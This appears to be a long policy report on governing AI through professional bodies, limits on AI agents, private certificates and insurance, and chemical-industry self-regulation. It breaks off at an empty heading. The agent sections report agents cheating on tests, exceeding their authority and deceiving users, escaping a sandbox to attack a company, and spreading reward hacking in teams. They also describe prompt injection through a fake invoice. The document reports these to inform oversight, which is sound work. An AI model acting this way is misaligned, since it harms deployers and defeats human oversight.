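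## Lawyers, doctors and software engineers: what professional bodies add

Nobody outside Waymo can see the targets its Safety Board approves, and a board member who approves a lax one has no licence to lose. A lawyer who files a false brief written with a chatbot can lose the right to practise, even where no rule mentions chatbots. Professional bodies can therefore put pressure on people inside a deployer, but how much depends on what stands behind their rules. In the United States, the position is roughly this:

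| | Lawyers | Doctors | Software engineers and data scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they need a licence? | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Who can stop them working? | State courts and bar authorities | State medical boards | Only their employer |
| Main guidance on AI | American Bar Association opinion | Medical association policies and a radiology recognition scheme | Codes of the computing societies |
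| Who tends to notice an error? | The other side's lawyer or the judge | Colleagues or the patient, if anyone | Users, if anyone |

### Old duties applied to a new tool

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association that publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers. State supreme courts adopt these rules, usually with changes, and enforce them. In July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the existing duties apply to generative AI:

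- Competence means understanding reasonably well what a tool can do and where it fails, and checking its output.
- Confidentiality means getting a client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the client's contract is not enough.
- Supervision means that a firm's managers must have a clear policy on AI and make sure that staff know it and follow it.

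The opinion also covers honesty towards courts and fees. A lawyer who charges by the hour cannot bill for hours that the tool saved.

The ABA does not specify how much checking is enough, saying it "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data). But judges in effect allow no invented citations to earlier cases. If a tool makes up one citation in a hundred, a brief with 30 citations will contain at least one fake about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰). A lawyer therefore cannot meet the limit just by buying a better tool, and has to look up every case. This is tedious but feasible, so a limit of zero is more reasonable here than for a hospital's sepsis alarm.

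### Counting the invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up, and defended them when the court asked questions. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has been counting such cases since. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

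The worldwide total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that it had reached 2,203 by October 2026, including 1,264 decisions from 2026. The other 939 were from 2025 or earlier, over 200 more than had been counted by the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many older decisions late. The figures for past years may therefore keep rising.

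The American figures come from Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, and from Vaquill's count of the database in October:

| Decisions in the United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, to 27 July 2026 | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Those involving a lawyer, to October 2026 | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 |

Most of the other cases involved people representing themselves, whom no professional body governs. Lee (2026) found the same in Britain, where lawyers accounted for only 18 of 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee, a barrister, warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

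Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. In Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the 2025 cases and 9% of the 2026 cases up to July, and the share they referred for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. These figures do not clearly support Langham's argument that judges have lost patience. Self-represented people made up about 60% of cases in both years, so a change in their share does not explain the fall, but some of the 2026 cases may not have reached a penalty yet.

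Fines of this size are probably too small to change behaviour. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, 26% of unchecked briefs contain a fake, and courts notice half of those. If 27% of the lawyers they catch pay $3,000, as the database suggests, skipping the check saves $600 and leads to an average of about $105 in fines (0.26 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000). Only shame, lost clients or the threat to the lawyer's licence would make checking worthwhile.

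### What the count says about compliance

The count shows that lawyers kept filing unchecked citations after Opinion 512 and the publicity around *Mata*. The database contains roughly one case for every 2,200 of the about 1.3 million lawyers in the United States. The share of lawyers who comply cannot be calculated from this, because nobody knows how many use AI for their briefs or how many fake citations courts miss.

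The trend is also ambiguous. Cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. The number of briefs written with AI probably did not grow that fast, so either lawyers were checking less carefully or courts were catching more fakes. After *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers had more reason to look for fakes, so the count could have risen even if the average lawyer became more careful.

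Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. A solo lawyer has no colleague to catch a mistake. But small firms also handle a great deal of ordinary litigation, and Pfefferkorn did not know how many briefs they file, so could not calculate whether they make more errors per brief. According to the think tank AEI, a large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, also apologised to a judge in April 2026 for invented citations.

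### A policy that a partner ignored

The law firm Butler Snow had an AI policy when its lawyers filed two motions containing five false citations in May 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two routine points and added them to the motions without looking them up. A more junior lawyer, William Cranford, checked Reeves's edits for typing errors and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. Reeves admitted that he knew about the firm's restrictions and broke them.

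A judge publicly reprimanded three Butler Snow lawyers over fake AI case citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, because earlier fines had not deterred others. The judge did not sanction the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the order cited the firm's repeated warnings, controls and policies. This is a clear example of decoupling, in which an organisation's practice differs from its formal policy. The breach was harder to catch because the person who broke the policy was senior.

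Other courts have held firms or their managers responsible. In June 2026 a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and the firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes what seems to be the same case, in which the lawyer admitted breaking a policy that required personal review. In California, a judge fined a managing partner $1,001 over a junior's false citation and ordered training in supervision, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff*.

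Holding the firm responsible gives it a reason to check that its policy works. After one such case, a large firm required every lawyer to check a document's citations or confirm that a colleague on the case had done so, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Under that rule, Cranford at Butler Snow would have had to ask whether anyone had looked up the partner's cases.

A licensing authority can also act against someone who ignores fines. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, after a complaint from the local bar association. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had cited four nonexistent cases, avoided admitting it until a judge asked directly, and paid none of the resulting $7,500 penalty by the time of her disciplinary hearing. She had also neglected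 several clients, so the case does not show what discipline a lawyer would face for invented citations alone. The suspension came about a year and a half after the false brief.

The rules are becoming more specific. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed a similar rule for anyone who signs a filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state's court rules already require this. These changes look more like learning than drift, because the profession is tightening its standard in response to failures.

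Checking only that a case exists would miss many errors. In 933 of the matters in the database, someone cited a real case for something it does not support. Demir tested whether AI models would notice this kind of mismatch by removing the right answer from 1,670 multiple-choice questions about what a case had decided. Six generative models, most of them inexpensive and all on low reasoning settings, chose a wrong answer instead of "none of these" 38% to 86% of the time. Demir halved the wrong citations by accepting the best model's answer only when a separate classification model agreed. A firm could use such a filter to find likely errors, but a lawyer would still have to read the cases.

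### What medical bodies ask of hospitals

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors but does not license them. It asks hospitals to make a senior executive accountable for AI, set up a working group, assess vendors before buying and monitor tools in use. It also says that an organisation should bear the liability if it requires doctors to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, but the AMA cannot make courts or legislators agree. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members do license doctors, said in 2024 that the doctor remains responsible for using AI appropriately.

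In June 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, launched a recognition scheme for institutions called the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI, or ARCH-AI. To qualify, a radiology department needs an AI governance group and an inventory of its algorithms, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities*. ACR's *Site Attestation Information* also requires local experts to have a documented process for assessing a model on the site's own data before long-term use. The site must then check periodically whether the model is working as intended.

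Like ISO/IEC 42001, the scheme covers process and apparently lets each site set its own minimum accuracy. Its checks are weaker than the ISO standard's because sites attest to their own compliance, according to ACR's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI*. There seems to be no reliable count of recognised sites, so uptake is hard to judge. In 2026, the ACR announced the first site outside the United States, the University Hospital of Bern. Most American hospitals that use predictive models already report testing some of them, so joining may require little change.

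The ACR has also approved its first practice parameter, or professional guideline, for AI in imaging. It covers how to choose, test and monitor tools, and applies to administrators and IT teams as well as doctors, according to The ICE Community. The ACR says its practice parameters are not meant to set a legal standard of care, but lawyers can still use them in malpractice cases as evidence of what careful departments do. A hospital that never joins ARCH-AI may therefore have to explain why it did not test a tool locally.

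The American College of Radiology (ACR) has set stricter requirements before. In 1987 it began accrediting breast X-ray clinics, also on a voluntary basis. Clinics had to submit images of patients and of a plastic test block containing hidden shapes. A clinic could pass only if reviewers saw at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three masses in the image of the block. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992, so a professional body can write a safety threshold that a legislature later enforces. The ACR could do something similar for AI by sending every site the same set of difficult scans, though a model might do well on those and still fail on the site's own patients.

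### Codes without a licence

Most programmers and data scientists need no licence, so their professional societies rely on codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which updated its code in 2018, tells members to take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members to put public safety first and disclose dangers promptly. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, says engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe.

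These rules are demanding, and the ACM's comes closer to forbidding a launch than anything in Opinion 512. But the harshest penalty either society can impose for breaking them is loss of membership, which programmers don't need in order to work.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reading the ACM code affects decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

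McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between participants who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One vignette asked whether to copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home, or to stay late at the office. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 5 of 49 would have copied the data, compared with 6 of 56 who had not seen it.

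However, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the code had changed the answers of 15 in every 100 professionals on an evenly divided question, a study of this size would have missed the effect about two times in three. The largest gap among professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code gave a particular answer, compared with 50% of the others. That gap would be statistically significant on its own, but with 11 questions, at least one gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The study also measured what people said they would do. Both groups had heard that the company valued ethics, so the study tested what the ACM's text adds to a general appeal to behave well. There seems to have been no direct replication.

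A more hopeful result came from a vignette about software that cheats on tests, like the code Volkswagen used to pass emissions checks. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest using such cases to teach developers. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and lawyers have repeated the mistake made in *Mata* even though the case is famous.

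Enforcing a code of conduct may matter more than having one. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined many earlier studies of unethical choices at work. Having a code made no detectable difference once they accounted for other factors, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. Most of this evidence comes from surveys, so the difference may arise because organisations that enforce their codes are also better run.

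### Who chooses the system, and who can refuse

A professional body governs individuals, but the organisation deploying an AI system usually chooses it. Suppose a hospital buys software that flags brain scans showing possible bleeding, and a purchasing committee skips the local test to save a month. If the software misses a bleed, the medical board can investigate the radiologist who trusted it but cannot discipline committee members who are not doctors.

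Law is a partial exception because in nearly every American state only lawyers may own a law firm. The people who choose a firm's AI tools are therefore usually licensed lawyers with a duty of supervision. This is why a court could fine the managing partner in California. A technology company's chief executive has no equivalent duty under the ACM code unless they are an ACM member.

Professionals can still influence the choice by refusing to take part, if the law protects them. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code can sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal, but it rejected the claim in that case, brought by a doctor who had objected to a drug trial. Illinois's highest court gave less protection in *Balla v. Gambro* (1991). A company had dismissed its in-house lawyer, who had objected to its plan to sell defective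 dialysis machines. The court held that he could not sue, partly because his professional duties already required him to report the danger.

Engineers without a licence have even less to rely on. In 1972 three engineers lost their jobs after warning that the automatic train control on San Francisco's new BART railway was unsafe. That October a train ran off the end of the line after a fault in the control system. The IEEE submitted a brief to the court supporting the engineers' right to put public safety first, but the engineers settled before the court ruled. The IEEE later gave them an award, but it could not get them their jobs back.

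### Should AI practitioners need a licence?

If the law required a licensed engineer to approve an AI system, a company would find it harder to replace one who refused, because the replacement would have to be willing to risk their own licence. Massachusetts used to exempt utilities from a similar requirement. In 2018, an overpressured natural gas network caused explosions and fires near Boston that killed one person. The utility's plan for replacing a pipe had overlooked the lines that sensed the pipe's pressure and, because of the exemption, no licensed engineer had approved the plan. The state ended the exemption within months.

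Licensing a profession requires an agreed body of knowledge to test people on. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought no existing body of knowledge could assure the public that software was safe. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. An exam on AI could go out of date faster than one on software engineering.

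Licensing also has drawbacks. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House review of evidence from many occupations, concluded that licences tend to raise prices, while most studies found no improvement in quality. A general licence for AI practitioners might also miss the people who set the limits. A retailer's head of complaints, for example, can decide how many wrong answers a chatbot may give with little programming knowledge and without being an AI practitioner.

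A narrower approach would require a licence only to approve particular high-risk systems, not to practise the whole occupation. Insurance already works somewhat like this. American insurers must appoint a qualified actuary, who signs a yearly opinion on whether the company has set aside enough money for claims. The company chooses and pays the actuary, who can nonetheless face professional discipline for a careless opinion. A hospital could likewise need a qualified person to sign off on each model's alert score and the local test behind it. That person would need a standard for judging the score, as actuaries have for reserves. Otherwise, the signature would only show who had agreed to the hospital's own limit.

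## AI agents in companies: insurers and private certificates

Given a goal, an AI agent plans the steps and carries them out with software tools, so it may send an email, place an order or edit a customer's record before anyone has read what it wrote. A chatbot only produces text, which people can check before they act on it, as a lawyer can by looking up its citations before filing a brief. No regulator seems to have set a limit on how often an agent may do something its owner did not authorise, so companies have to set their own, and certifiers and insurers have begun selling them help.

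### Limits on what an agent can do

With an agent, a deployer can limit what the system is able to do as well as how often it may be wrong. An invented chain of garden centres, whose agent reorders stock, might set these limits:

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read stock records and email 60 approved suppliers. It cannot open payroll files or add a supplier. |
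| Spending caps | £5,000 per order and £20,000 per day |
| Approval points | A buyer must approve any order over £1,000. |
| Ways to undo | Orders wait an hour before they go out, and the database keeps the old version of every record. |

These limits are easier to check than an error rate. The chain can tell the agent to order £6,000 of compost and see whether the order goes through. It needs the daily cap as well, because an agent that cannot place one order for £6,000 may place two for £3,000. An agent can still do damage without breaking any of these rules, for example by ordering Christmas trees in January. The chain also cannot take back an email once the supplier has read it.

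Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest a test for which rules a company can enforce while the agent is working. The company must be able to see the action before or as it happens, decide without much ambiguity whether it breaks the rule, and step in early enough to matter. A spending cap meets all three conditions. "Treat small growers fairly" fails the second, so a person has to judge whether the agent has complied. If the company cannot intervene in time but keeps good logs, it can still audit the agent's actions afterwards.

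Limits on agents can weaken over time in at least two ways. Managers may add permissions one at a time, each for a good reason, until the agent can do almost anything. People may also start approving the agent's requests without reading them, as a buyer who approves 80 orders a day and has rejected none for three months is probably doing. Both changes are easier to detect than a loosened target at a robotaxi company, because most business software can record each permission change and approval with its date.

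### What companies asked NIST for

NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents and received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise them. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. The most common practical requests were:

- giving each agent only the access it needs and isolating it from other systems
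- enforcing at least some rules outside the AI model
- giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that the company can cancel quickly
- requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences
- monitoring agents as they work and being able to reverse what they did

The second request addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A fake invoice might contain an instruction for the garden centres' agent to send payments to a new bank account. Some respondents cited research in which determined attackers got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. The chain should therefore have the payment system itself block the agent from changing bank details, rather than rely on telling the agent never to do so.

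Outside controls can fail too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of these common requests is for a maximum failure rate. Researchers at Princeton came closest to specifying one, arguing that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Even at 99.9%, an agent that places 20,000 orders a year would get 20 wrong.

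Many respondents sell what they recommend. Okta, for example, sells identity management and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". The advice may still be sound, but Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the company whose design becomes the standard would gain a lasting advantage. They also expect voluntary NIST guidance to be used in negligence cases, government contracts and insurers' criteria.

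### Estimating the expected loss

A deployer can estimate what an agent's unauthorised actions will cost in a year with a simple formula:

expected loss = *N* × *r* × *L* × *u*

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *r* is the share of tasks in which the agent does something unauthorised, *L* is the average loss when it does, and *u* is the share of those actions that nobody catches in time.

The garden centres' agent will place 20,000 orders a year. Before launch, the chain lets it draft 600 orders without sending them and finds nothing unauthorised, so it can be 95% confident that *r* is below 3/600, or 0.5%. It puts the average loss at £400 and thinks its checks will miss a quarter of the bad orders. The expected loss is then at most

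20,000 × 0.005 × £400 × 0.25 = £10,000 a year.

Narrower permissions reduce *r*, caps reduce *L*, and approval points reduce *u*. The £400 average could include a rare, very large loss, with 999 of every thousand bad orders costing £200 and one costing £200,000. In that case, a cap of £5,000 per order would bring the average down to about £205, roughly halving the expected loss. It would also rule out the £200,000 mistake, which the chain would otherwise miss only about once in 40 years and which a trial would almost certainly never reveal.

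The formula treats *u* as a fixed number, which is optimistic if agents hide what they do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to deceive someone. The buyer should therefore check the suppliers' invoices rather than the agent's account of what it ordered.

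### Why test rates are not field rates

A company without its own trial might take *r* from a public test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes exploiting a loophole and crossing a boundary. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Putting the published rates into the garden centres' formula gives very different losses:

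| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Expected yearly loss if *r* were the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | £16,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | £82,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | £160,000 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | £1,018,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | £1,256,000 |

The differences between models are large enough to matter, but the losses in the last column are not forecasts. The test rates would be too high for real orders, because a test of cheating has to include chances to cheat and most orders for compost offer none. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% too, but its true rate on the test could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, which would put the loss between £24,000 and £156,000.

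Cheating rates also change with the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. A strict warning against cheating that listed forbidden behaviour cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it increased cheating in four of the models. A deployer that words its instructions differently from the tester could therefore get a much higher or lower rate from the same model.

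User reports cannot show how often agents go wrong in the field. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 unverified complaints about agents from public posts. About 41% describe negligible harm, and 3.4% describe severe or irreversible harm. Nobody knows how many tasks those users gave their agents, and people rarely post about tasks that went well.

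The ranking of models may be more useful than the rates, but it changes with the danger being tested. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, yet two of them did best against prompt injection. Attackers with 15 different attempts succeeded against those two less than 3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company whose agent reads email from strangers should probably give the prompt injection results more weight.

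Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so readers have to trust its policy on conflicts of interest. Some testers disclose more. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees.

### Teams of agents

Companies often divide a job among several agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, with a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to prioritise.

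Researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the software written by the team had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from results on another task.

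Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed it missing patients they were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. This table shows the average effect on the share of sepsis cases caught, across all five models:

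| Arrangement | Change from the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all the agents | +12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | +15.2 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | +26.4 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | +31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points |

The specification alone helped only modestly and unevenly. Combining it with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A company should therefore be wary of replacing a human approval point with a second agent.

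The successful safety lead had authority to change any file in the project, which conflicts with the advice to NIST that each agent should have as little access as possible. A lead that could only stop the work, not change it, might be a good compromise, but the study did not test one. The study also covered only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Companies should probably remove rejected work from the records their agents share. A cheating rate measured on one agent working alone could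 be far too low for a team, even though it may be too high for ordinary orders.

A safety lead is harder to arrange when the garden centres' buying agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, because neither company controls both agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases in a framework for the Australian government.

### Private certificates and insurance

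A deployer can buy outside approval for an AI agent. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. To be certified, a company must have safeguards against unauthorised actions, pass a yearly audit, and have outsiders test the agent at least every three months. The tests go beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but AIUC-1 apparently sets no maximum failure rate.

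The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association whose members include large cloud companies, launched STAR for AI in the same year. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its safeguards and publishes the answers. At the second, it also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The questionnaire draws on a list of 243 control objectives, none of which limits how often a system may fail.

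Insurers affect deployers mainly through what they refuse to cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A few insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 that pays out if an AI system performs worse than a level written into the contract.

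| Scheme | Who wrote it | Who earns from it | What it requires | Performance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside advisers | AIUC, auditors and testing firms | Safeguards, a yearly audit and quarterly tests | Apparently none |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | The Alliance and, at level 2, certifiers | A published questionnaire and, at level 2, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None |
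| AI exclusions | Verisk and individual insurers | Insurers, which avoid claims | Nothing, but the company loses cover | None |
| Performance cover | The insurer and its customer | The insurer | An assessment of the system | Yes, agreed in each contract |

Only performance cover sets a number, which the two parties can choose freely. The payment also goes to the company that bought the policy, which may not be the one harmed.

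AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and sells insurance to companies that meet it. If it shares in the losses on those policies, it has a financial reason to want strict tests, unlike an ordinary certifier. If it earns only a commission, it gains more from certifying many customers than from testing them strictly.

### Will insurers discipline deployers?

In theory, an insurer can do much of a regulator's work by charging careless companies more. If an insurer added 40% to expected losses for costs and profit, two garden-centre chains with expected losses of £16,000 and £160,000 would pay premiums of £22,400 and £224,000. The riskier chain could save a great deal by choosing a better model.

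This works only if the insurer can tell the chains apart. If it cannot, it has to charge both about £123,200. The safer chain will refuse to pay that for cover worth £16,000, and the insurer will be left with the riskier one, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Insurers normally use past claims to tell good risks from bad ones. An insurer needs about 96 claims to estimate their frequency to within 20%, by the calculation RAND applied to road deaths. If one customer in 200 has a serious claim each year, an insurer with 1,000 customers would need about 19 years to collect that many. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Much of the claims data would therefore describe agents that were no longer in use.

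Trout and co-authors propose pricing insurance policies partly on test results and pooling insurers' records of incidents. Test results would at least separate a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs from one that cheats in 62.8%. But an insurer that uses them is as uncertain as the deployer about how often a model cheats in real use. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from this insurance market, and the co-authors include staff of insurers and AI developers.

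According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to agents is currently "silent", meaning it falls under older policies that do not mention AI or charge for it. An insurer that does not know it is covering an agent cannot ask for a spending cap. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

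Cyber insurance went through a similar stage. After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly exclude such attacks. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the next year.

Prices were weakly related to risk even in policies meant to cover cyberattacks. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers had so little data that they used prices from competitors or from other kinds of insurance.

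Ransomware then made cyber insurance much less profitable. The rating agency Fitch found that claims and related legal costs on American stand-alone cyber policies rose from about 34% of premiums in 2018 to 73% in 2020. Insurers responded by raising prices and demanding better security, especially multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance cost 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. By 2022 claims had fallen to roughly 45% of premiums.

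That fall does not prove that customers became safer. If premiums double and claims stay the same, a ratio of 73% drops to about 37%. Better evidence comes from a 2023 study by Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, which compared customers' answers about security with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those with broad multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely. Careful companies differ in other ways too, so neither figure measures the effect of the safeguard alone. Still, the study suggests that insurers can learn which safeguards matter once they have enough claims, and that multi-factor authentication, which they pushed hardest, was not the safeguard most strongly linked to fewer incidents.

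Insurers also have trouble knowing whether customers do what they promise. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the manufacturer used it only for its firewall, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. The insurer, much like a court, learned of the problem only after the harm had occurred.

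An insurer can verify an agent's spending cap remotely more easily than it can verify a company's security habits. It could require read-only access to the agent's permissions and raise the premium if the customer loosened them. But three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at those developers for now. An insurer that follows this advice has little financial reason to ask what its customers would do if the model itself failed.

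## Chemicals and nuclear power: two long records of industry self-regulation

American chemical companies and nuclear utilities have regulated themselves since the 1980s, in each case after a disaster that damaged the whole industry's reputation. Chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, and nuclear plants must report their unplanned shutdowns. Researchers can therefore compare what companies promised with what they did over many years, which nobody can yet do for AI agents.

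### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Canada's chemical industry had launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it a few years later and made it a condition of membership.

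Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, products and communication with neighbours. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

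Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". From 1996 companies could volunteer for a review by their peers. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that this review did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law.

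In 1992 campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about one plant in ten answered all nine (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

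### Did members pollute less?

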